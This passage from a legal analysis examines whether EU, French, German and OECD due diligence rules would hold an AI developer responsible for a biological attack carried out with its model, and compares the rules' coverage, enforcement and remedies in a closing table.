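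In the test case, the developer could probably justify a staged release on its own servers if it showed that its filters stopped most attempts at misuse by skilled users and that it could close the remaining gaps quickly. It would struggle to justify publishing the weights, because it could not close gaps afterwards.

### What is "reasonably available"

Appropriate measures must also be "reasonably available to the company", which excludes safeguards that do not yet exist and measures that only others can take. The developer cannot give the police more staff or make every gene synthesis company screen its orders. It also cannot be expected to identify every user of a file that anyone may copy, although it can decide not to publish the file.

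Cost can also make a measure unreasonable, but leading developers will seldom be able to rely on this argument. By mid-2026 Anthropic held roughly $132 billion in cash and investments it could quickly draw on, according to Muppidi and Hirsch. A company with such reserves could afford more testers, better filters and a delay of several months.

A developer's existing spending commitments should not reduce its duty, even if it needs revenue from new models to meet them. Contracts for computing power and other infrastructure listed in Anthropic's prospectus could total up to $807 billion, according to a New York Times tally that Muppidi and Hirsch report, and some require payment whether or not the company uses the capacity. But a developer chooses such obligations itself, and the directive expressly includes the business plan among the things a company may have to change. If long-term contracts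 could make caution unreasonable, a developer could reduce its duty by borrowing and spending more.

Competition is a more serious objection. If the developer withholds the model and a rival releases an equally capable one, the developer loses sales and the public may be no safer. thezvi reads Anthropic's prospectus as ruling out a slowdown by Anthropic alone and supporting only an industry-wide one. The objection is strong when an equivalent model is already freely available, because withholding another prevents very little. If the developer only predicts that a rival will catch up, the objection is weaker, since even a few months' delay gives governments and laboratories time to prepare.

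Delay is also possible. Anthropic postponed training a powerful new model over security concerns, according to its prospectus, as reported in The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues*. Other developers may not be able to do the same with every model, but an authority could reasonably ask a company of similar size why it could not wait.

### After an attack

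If an attack takes place, the impact is actual and Article 11 applies. The developer must take appropriate measures to end the impact or, if it cannot do so immediately, to minimise its extent. If it runs the model on its own servers, it could close the attacker's accounts, block similar requests and suspend the model's biological functions. If it has published the weights, it could do little more than warn the authorities, help them understand what the attacker had learned and ask websites to remove copies of the model.

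Under Article 12, a company must provide remediation if it caused or jointly caused the impact. This may include paying victims and reimbursing public authorities for necessary remedial measures. After a large biological attack, these costs could exceed the value of any company. The directive limits the remediation a company owes to match its share of involvement, but gives no method for dividing responsibility between the developer and the attacker.

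### The AI Act

The EU's AI Act already addresses this danger much more directly. Article 55 applies to providers of general-purpose models with systemic risk, and the act presumes that a model poses such risk if its training used more than 10²⁵ computing operations. Providers must test these models, including by trying to provoke harmful outputs. They must also assess and mitigate systemic risks that may arise from a model's development, release or use, report serious incidents, and protect the model against theft.

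Because the AI Act's wording includes "use", a provider cannot claim that misuse by a customer is outside its duties under the act. Whether a company's duties cover such misuse is the most troublesome question under the directive. The act also sets no minimum turnover or number of employees for these obligations, so Mistral must comply for any model that qualifies.

The Commission published a code of practice in July 2025 that developers can sign to help show that they comply. Its safety and security chapter covers chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear risks, and cyberattacks. Before release, a signatory must decide whether a model's systemic risks are acceptable, and must hold the model back or add safeguards if they are not. The developer in the test case would get much more practical guidance from the code than from the directive.

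Article 1(3) of the directive leaves human rights obligations in other EU laws untouched. It also provides that if a provision of the directive conflicts with another EU law that pursues the same objectives and contains more extensive or more specific obligations, the other law prevails to the extent of the conflict.

Under the directive's text, the AI Act prevails only where the two laws conflict, so it does not replace the directive for everything concerning AI models, even if it is the more specific law. Conflicts should be rare. For example, a company can follow the code of practice and also consult stakeholders under the directive. It can also reassess a model continuously under the AI Act without breaching the directive's requirement to check at least every five years.

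In practice, a supervisory authority would probably accept the same tests and safeguards under both laws. Commission officials who enforce the AI Act are likely to understand dangerous capabilities better than a national authority that usually handles cases about factories and farms. If the developer had followed the code carefully, the authority would need a good reason to find its measures inadequate.

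### What the directive would add

The directive would add little to the precautions that a large developer must already take if it sells its most capable models in Europe. It would add more in other cases.

The AI Act applies when a provider places a model on the EU market. If the developer in the test case released the model only in America and Asia, it could avoid Article 55 for that model. It would still owe the duty under the directive if it earned enough in the EU from its other products, because the directive covers a company's operations worldwide. This difference could matter a good deal because developers sometimes keep new products out of Europe for legal reasons.

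The directive also applies regardless of a danger's scale within the Union. An attack on a city in Kenya would count even if it had no effect in Europe, whereas the AI Act addresses systemic risks at Union level. The difference is greatest for cyberattacks and chemical weapons, because a contagious disease that starts elsewhere may reach Europe anyway.

Specialised models, such as programs that design proteins or predict how a virus might change, are a third case. They may be too narrow to count as general-purpose models. If a large pharmaceutical or technology company developed one, the directive would apply regardless of how much computing power the training used. But most such programs come from universities and small firms, which are outside the directive.

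The directive would also give outsiders more ways to intervene. Under Article 26, anyone with objective reasons to believe that a company is breaking the rules can submit a concern to a supervisory authority. The authority must assess it and explain the result, and people with a legitimate interest under national law can have a court review what the authority did. The directive would add remediation as well, since the AI Act does not require developers to compensate victims.

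### Fines and orders

Member states must set penalties that are effective, proportionate and dissuasive, but the maximum fine is 3% of a company's net worldwide turnover. Anthropic's revenue for the 12 months to September 2026 was about $35 billion, according to thezvi. Its maximum fine would be about $1.05 billion, less than six days' sales at its third-quarter rate. OpenAI's maximum would be $390 million, based on its reported 2025 revenue.

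Such a fine might not deter a developer racing to release its model first. Article 27 requires authorities to consider the severity and duration of the breach and what the company gained from it, but the cap applies even if the gain was greater. The maximum fine for providers of general-purpose models under the AI Act is also 3% of worldwide turnover, or €15 million if that is higher. If authorities pursued a company under both laws for the same release, they would have to keep the combined penalty proportionate.

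Orders could matter more than fines. Under Article 25, an authority can order a company to end a breach and not repeat it, and can adopt interim measures where there is "an imminent risk of severe and irreparable harm". It might use interim measures to stop a developer from publishing a model's weights the following week. The developer would object that the release was imminent but an attack was not. The authority could answer that the release is the step that matters because no later order could undo it, which is a sensible reading.

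An authority that finds a breach must normally give the company time to correct it. That works for a missing complaints procedure, but not for a model that thousands of people have already downloaded. To use its powers effectively, an authority would have to begin before release, but the directive does not require developers to notify it of new models.

### Claims for damages

The 2026 amendments leave liability to national law, so families of people killed in the railway station attack would have to base their claims on that law. Under an ordinary negligence rule, they would probably have to show that the developer was at fault and that its fault caused the deaths. Causation would be difficult to prove if the attacker could have found the same information elsewhere.

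If a court holds the company liable, Article 29 entitles the victims to full compensation, but not punitive damages. They have at least five years to sue, and the period does not begin until the breach has ended and they know, or can reasonably be expected to know, who was responsible and that the breach harmed them. If their claim is plausible, a court must also be able to order the company to disclose evidence. The victims' lawyers could therefore obtain the test report even if the developer never published it, although the court would have to protect confidential information.

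The amendments also removed a rule that would have made the liability provisions apply even when the law of a non-EU country governed the claim. If the attack happened in Kenya, a European court would usually apply Kenyan law to the claim for damages, so the victims' chances of compensation would depend on that law. The supervisory authority could still fine the developer.

### What member states can add

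Article 4(2) lets member states adopt more specific rules for particular products or situations. It also lets them adopt stricter rules on consultation, remediation, civil liability and other matters outside the directive's core provisions on identifying, ranking and preventing adverse impacts.

A member state might try to extend the duty to smaller companies as a stricter rule, since the thresholds in Article 2 are not among the core provisions. France could then apply the duty to Mistral. But the 2026 amendments were meant to confine the duty to the largest companies, and a court might decide that extending it departs from the core provisions.

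A specific national rule on assessing AI misuse would conflict with the AI Act, which is meant to give AI developers a single set of rules throughout the EU. The directive permits more specific national rules, but that permission does not override the AI Act. A national law that set its own conditions for releasing models would face an immediate legal challenge, while one that only gave victims a right to damages would be less vulnerable.

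### The 2031 review

Under Article 36, the Commission must report on the directive by 26 July 2031 and every five years after that, with a proposal for new legislation if appropriate. The first report must consider whether the annex needs changing in light of international developments and whether it should cover additional adverse impacts. The article's only example is harm to good governance.

The Commission must also consider whether to lower the thresholds to 1,000 employees and €450 million in turnover, and whether companies in high-risk sectors need their own rules. Either change could bring in developers that the present thresholds leave out. It must review the definition of the chain of activities as well. For mass-casualty misuse, restoring the "use" of a product to that definition would achieve more than adding a sentence about AI to the annex. This is because the annex already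 lists the right to life, and the doubt is mostly about whether a company's duty covers crimes its customers commit.

The review is due only two years after the national rules start to apply, when authorities may have decided few cases and perhaps none about AI. If the Commission then proposed an amendment, Parliament and the Council would have to agree on it, and member states would need time to write it into national law. The model in the test case would be released in 2030, several years before any such change could take effect.

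## The right to life in French and German law and the OECD guidelines

France and Germany required human rights due diligence from large companies before the European Union did, and both national laws still apply while governments transpose the directive. Neither law contains the directive's entry on the right to life. A claimant who brought the test case under either law, or under the voluntary guidelines of the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD), would avoid some but not all of the difficulties described so far.

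### The French duty of vigilance

France's duty of vigilance law of 27 March 2017 applies to French companies that, at the end of two consecutive financial years, have at least 5,000 employees, counting their subsidiaries in France, or at least 10,000, counting their subsidiaries anywhere. The law has no turnover threshold.

These companies must publish a vigilance plan and carry it out. The Paris appeal court's ruling on the postal group La Poste, *Arrêt du 17 juin 2025* (Cour d'appel de Paris, 2025), quotes the provisions on which companies are covered and what the plan must contain. The plan has five parts and must contain reasonable measures to identify risks and prevent serious harm to human rights and fundamental freedoms, to people's health and safety, and to the environment.

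- A risk map identifies, analyses and ranks the risks.
- The company regularly assesses its subsidiaries, subcontractors and suppliers against that map.
- It takes suitable action to reduce risks or prevent serious harm.
- It sets up an alert mechanism, which it must draw up together with the representative trade unions.
- It monitors its measures and evaluates whether they work.

A claimant would hardly need Article 6 of the Covenant under the French duty of vigilance law. The law covers serious harm to people's health and safety, which a biological attack would obviously cause, and it protects "persons", not only workers. The claimant would not have to discuss security guards or the weight of General Comment 36, or show an "abuse", because the French law does not use that word.

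But the French law still requires the harm to result from the activities of the company, of companies it controls, or of subcontractors and suppliers with which it has an established commercial relationship. Customers are not on this list, so the developer would argue, as it would under the directive, that a customer's crime is not one of its activities. This argument would be somewhat weaker in France, because there is less reason to think that the French legislature wanted to exclude harm during use. The EU's legislators removed product use from a definition that had included it, whereas the French law has no definition of a downstream chain. A French court could more easily treat the release of the model as the company's own activity and the deaths as its result.

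In 2017 France's Constitutional Council struck out the fines that Parliament had attached to the duty of vigilance, because terms such as "human rights" were too vague to justify a punishment. The duty is now enforced through civil procedure. Anyone with a legitimate interest can give the company formal notice and, if it does not comply within three months, ask a court to order it to. Victims can also claim damages for harm that proper vigilance would have avoided. The directive's long annex makes a claimant's argument more complicated but gives authorities a firmer basis for fines.

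### What the La Poste ruling requires

The union SUD PTT sued La Poste in December 2021 over its vigilance plan. Two years later a Paris court ordered the company to improve four of the plan's five parts, and the appeal court upheld all four orders. Cour d'appel de Paris' *Premier arrêt au fond de la chambre 5-12* (2025) describes the appeal ruling as the first decision on the merits by the court's chamber for vigilance cases. In early 2026, Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *La Poste lawsuit (re undocumented workers in subsidiaries, France)* still described La Poste as the only company a court had found in breach of the vigilance law. La Poste (2025) said in a press statement that the appeal court had substantially corrected the lower court's interpretation, although the company lost on every order it had challenged.

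The Cour d'appel de Paris held that the risk map must show the most serious risks separately from the measures against them, which is the most useful part of the ruling for an AI case. In its plan, La Poste had mostly given the risk that remained after its existing precautions, and described it as "minor" or "under control". On this view, a developer could not report only that misuse was unlikely with its filters on. In the test case, it would have to record how much the model helps a trained group with the filters off, then explain what the filters do.

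The court also found the map too general. The map listed workplace accidents at subcontractors but not traffic offences, although La Poste was already checking drivers' licences and alcohol levels. It also omitted illegal work, despite evidence that this was a significant risk. An AI developer's map that listed only "misuse" would have the same defect if the developer's own tests had found a route to a biological weapon. The court accepted that a map could be brief as long as it was precise, so the developer would not have to publish details that might help an attacker.

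La Poste had complained that ranking risks by severity alone distorts the result, because probability matters too. The court called severity the decisive criterion, but it also described the areas that need attention as those where harm is most likely and most serious, which is close to the directive's own phrase. A developer could therefore repeat its argument that a very rare catastrophe does not meet the likelihood requirement. It would probably struggle to persuade a court that had called severity decisive.

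All this concerns planning. The lower court refused to order particular precautions, such as ending contracts with subcontractors that used undeclared labour. The union did not appeal that refusal, so the appeal court did not consider the part of the plan on preventive action. Its ruling supports an order to put biological misuse on the risk map, but does not settle whether a judge could bar a developer from putting a model on the market.

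The French law does not seem to cover any of the leading AI developers, because Mistral has too few employees and the American developers are not French companies. For now the law matters more to large French groups that build other companies' models into their own products, because the groups' decisions about design and access count as their own activities. The appeal court noted that the directive will lead to changes in the 2017 law, so the law's broad wording may not last.

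### The German list of prohibitions

Germany's Supply Chain Due Diligence Act has applied since January 2023. It now covers companies with at least 1,000 employees in Germany that have their head office or a branch there. The Act lists prohibitions rather than rights, and none of them covers the taking of life in general. A company must look for situations in which the facts make a breach of a prohibition sufficiently probable.

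The closest specific item concerns security forces and was probably the model for the guards example in the directive. It prohibits a company from using guards to protect a project if they injure "life or limb" for lack of instruction or control, so releasing an AI model cannot breach it. The items on workplace safety and pollution do not fit a terrorist attack either.

The catch-all in item 12 prohibits other conduct that is "directly capable" of impairing a protected right in a particularly serious way, if its unlawfulness is "obvious" on a reasonable assessment of the circumstances. An omission counts only if it breaches a duty to act. The right to life is a protected right because the Act takes these rights from treaties that include the Covenant.

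A claimant in the test case would rely on the publication of the weights. Conduct need only be capable of impairing the right, so nobody has to have died, and few impairments are more serious than mass killing. The word "directly" is harder to satisfy, because the attackers still have to make the weapon and decide to use it. The word "obvious" is harder still, because selling or publishing a general-purpose model is normally lawful and the claimant would need to find another rule that this release broke. The EU's AI Act could supply one if the developer had published the weights without assessing or mitigating the danger, but the claim would then depend mostly on the AI Act.

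The developer could also argue that an attack is not sufficiently probable, though this defence may not be strong. Under German police law, the authorities may act on a lower probability when the possible harm is graver. If the supervisory authority read the Supply Chain Act the same way, a small chance of a very large attack could be enough.

The Act is more helpful to the claimant on the company's own role. It defines a company's own business area as every activity that pursues its business goal, expressly including making and marketing products, whereas the directive leaves "own operations" undefined. An authority could therefore examine the decision to release the model. The supply chain ends with delivery to the end customer, so the developer would not have to monitor what each customer did with the model afterwards.

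### The German Act in 2026

The Federal Office for Economic Affairs and Export Control (BAFA) enforces the Act and can fine the largest companies up to 2% of annual turnover. The Act creates no new right to damages. The federal government's amending bill, *Entwurf eines Gesetzes zur Änderung des Lieferkettensorgfaltspflichtengesetzes* (2025), is meant to make the Act less burdensome until a law transposing the directive replaces it. According to the Bundestag's *Plenum berät über Vorlagen zum Lieferkettengesetz* (2026), which accompanied the first reading on 16 January, the bill would abolish the reporting duty and punish only serious breaches, but keep the due diligence duties.

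Without waiting for parliament, the economics ministry told BAFA in September 2025 to pursue only "serious" violations, and since November 2025 companies have been unable to use the online form for their annual reports, as Taylor Wessing's *The Supply Chain Due Diligence Act (LkSG) is undergoing radical change* (2026) explains. The limit to serious violations should in principle make little difference to mass-casualty misuse, since ignoring evidence that a product helps people commit mass murder would be serious by any standard. The lack of supervision is a bigger problem. In August 2026 ZDFheute's *Reiche bremst Lieferkettengesetz aus* reported that hardly anyone was checking compliance, and ZDFheute's *Lieferkettengesetz unter Druck* accused the ministry of systematically weakening BAFA's controls.

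The bill does not appear to have become law by mid-November 2026. In July the governing coalition agreed to transpose the directive without going beyond it. According to taz's *Reformpaket der Koalition*, this would leave about 150 companies with due diligence duties, roughly a tenth of those the Act once covered. *Umsetzung der Corporate Sustainability Due Diligence Directive nach der Omnibus-I-Richtlinie* (Grabosch 2026), a legal opinion for a campaign coalition, argues that international and EU law restrict how far Germany may weaken its existing rules. Company liability is also unsettled. *JETZT* (Otten 2026), a blog post of 10 November for the environmental group Robin Wood, urged readers to write to the justice minister because her ministry was making the important decisions on liability.

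In the test case, replacing the Act with the directive's wording would help the claimant, because the right to life would be on the list and the claimant would no longer have to prove that the release was obviously unlawful. However, far fewer companies would owe the duty.

### The OECD Guidelines and the use of a product

The OECD Guidelines for Multinational Enterprises on Responsible Business Conduct, last updated in 2023, are recommendations from about fifty governments to companies operating in or from their countries. They recommend due diligence on harm that a company causes, contributes to or is directly linked to through a business relationship. The UN Guiding Principles use the same three categories. The EU Agency for Fundamental Rights (FRA) notes that a company's responsibility under both standards extends to all internationally recognised human rights, including those in the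 Covenant. Applying the Guidelines to the right to life therefore does not require interpreting an annex entry.

Under the 2023 commentary, business relationships include entities that buy, license or use a company's products, so a firm that builds an application on a developer's model is clearly covered. Private consumers generally are not, but the commentary accepts that a company can contribute to harm they cause, which is almost exactly the situation in the railway station case. The developer would be involved if releasing the model with weak safeguards had contributed substantially to the attack, whether or not it had a contract with the attacker. The FRA similarly describes due diligence in general as anchored in rights "and not in contractual or business relationships".

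The Guidelines therefore give a fairly clear, though not legally binding, answer to the question on which the claimant's argument under the directive is weakest.

### The OECD's guidance for AI

Two OECD committees approved the *Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI* (OECD, 2026) on 26 January. According to Petterson's *Analysis of the OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI*, the OECD published it on 19 February, during the AI summit in India. The guidance applies the Guidelines to suppliers, developers and users of AI systems.

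The OECD warns that "public and private malign actors" may exploit AI systems, and that the dual-use potential of systems designed to be innocuous can lead to harmful uses. It also recalls that, under the 2023 Guidelines, developers of new technology should anticipate its adverse impacts. A developer that followed the guidance could hardly exclude terrorist misuse from its assessment on the ground that it had not built the model for that purpose. The guidance also counts distributing open-source software as deployment, so it covers developers that publish their model weights.

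The warning names no particular weapon and sets no threshold for when a danger becomes unacceptable. This is partly deliberate, because the OECD takes what it calls a "risk-agnostic" approach, leaving each company to decide which risks to prioritise. The Australian government's contact point for the Guidelines (AusNCP), in *OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI* (2026), calls the document the most comprehensive guidance on AI risk management available. The civil society network OECD Watch, in *New OECD Due Diligence Guidance for Responsible AI*, regrets that the text does not identify AI's many human and environmental risks. The trade union body TUAC makes the same complaint about risks to workers in *Risk-agnostic approach of new OECD AI guidance a missed opportunity for workers*. The omission may matter even more for mass-casualty misuse, because companies have decades of practice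 with labour risks but very little to guide them in weighing a small chance of a million deaths against more ordinary harms.

The OECD also cautions companies against treating the guidance as a blueprint for complying with the law. A developer that followed every step could still breach the directive.

### Complaints to national contact points

Each government that adheres to the Guidelines must have a national contact point. Any person or organisation can bring a complaint to it about a company that operates or is based in the country, even if the conduct took place elsewhere. The contact point offers mediation, may make recommendations and must publish a final statement. It cannot fine the company or order it to pay damages.

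No contact point seems to have published a decision on an AI developer's responsibility for lethal misuse of its model. The closest precedent is probably a British case about spyware. In 2013 campaigners complained that Bahrain had used software from the surveillance company Gamma International against activists. The UK contact point could not establish that Gamma had supplied it, but still criticised the company for having no human rights policy and inadequate due diligence. A contact point could likewise examine an AI developer's precautions without first proving who had used the model. But Gamma sold surveillance tools to governments, and the risk of repression is much more closely tied to the purpose of those tools than the risk of a biological attack is to the purpose of a chatbot.

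### What developers promise and what the UN has added

Microsoft, Google and Meta have each published a commitment to respect human rights in line with the UN Guiding Principles. These commitments cover the right to life because the Principles refer to the International Covenant on Civil and Political Rights. But they are general, and do not specify how dangerous a model must be for the company to withhold it.

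OpenAI and Anthropic have been more specific in their safety frameworks, which use the language of risk management rather than human rights. OpenAI's Preparedness Framework of April 2025, for example, defined severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. That definition would help a complainant more than most human rights policies would, since it shows that the company already regards mass killing as something it has to guard against. But companies can rewrite such documents whenever they like. In February 2025, Google removed from its AI principles a pledge not to develop AI for weapons.

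Recent UN work on business and AI offers little help with the threshold. In June 2025 the UN Working Group on Business and Human Rights, a panel of independent experts, reported to the Human Rights Council on governments and companies that buy and deploy AI systems. Discrimination and privacy are more immediate problems for these buyers than an attack by a stranger. The UN human rights office's June 2026 report is mainly about what states must do.

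The table compares the four instruments as they would apply to the test case.

| Instrument | Source of the right | Downstream use | Who is covered | Enforcement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| The directive | Annex entry tied to Article 6(1) of the Covenant | Outside the chain of activities, but possibly an impact of own operations | EU companies with over 5,000 employees and €1.5bn turnover; foreign companies with over €1.5bn EU turnover | Orders and fines; damages only under national law |
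| French law of 2017 | Serious harm to human rights or to health and safety | Not mentioned, but possibly a result of the company's activities | French companies with 5,000 employees in France or 10,000 worldwide | Court orders and damages; no fines |
| German Act | Catch-all for serious and obviously unlawful conduct | Chain ends at delivery; the release is the company's own business | Companies with a head office or branch and 1,000 employees in Germany | Fines, but few checks in 2026 |
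| OECD Guidelines | All internationally recognised human rights | Covered if the company contributes or has a direct link | Multinational companies operating in or from adhering countries | Mediation and public statements |
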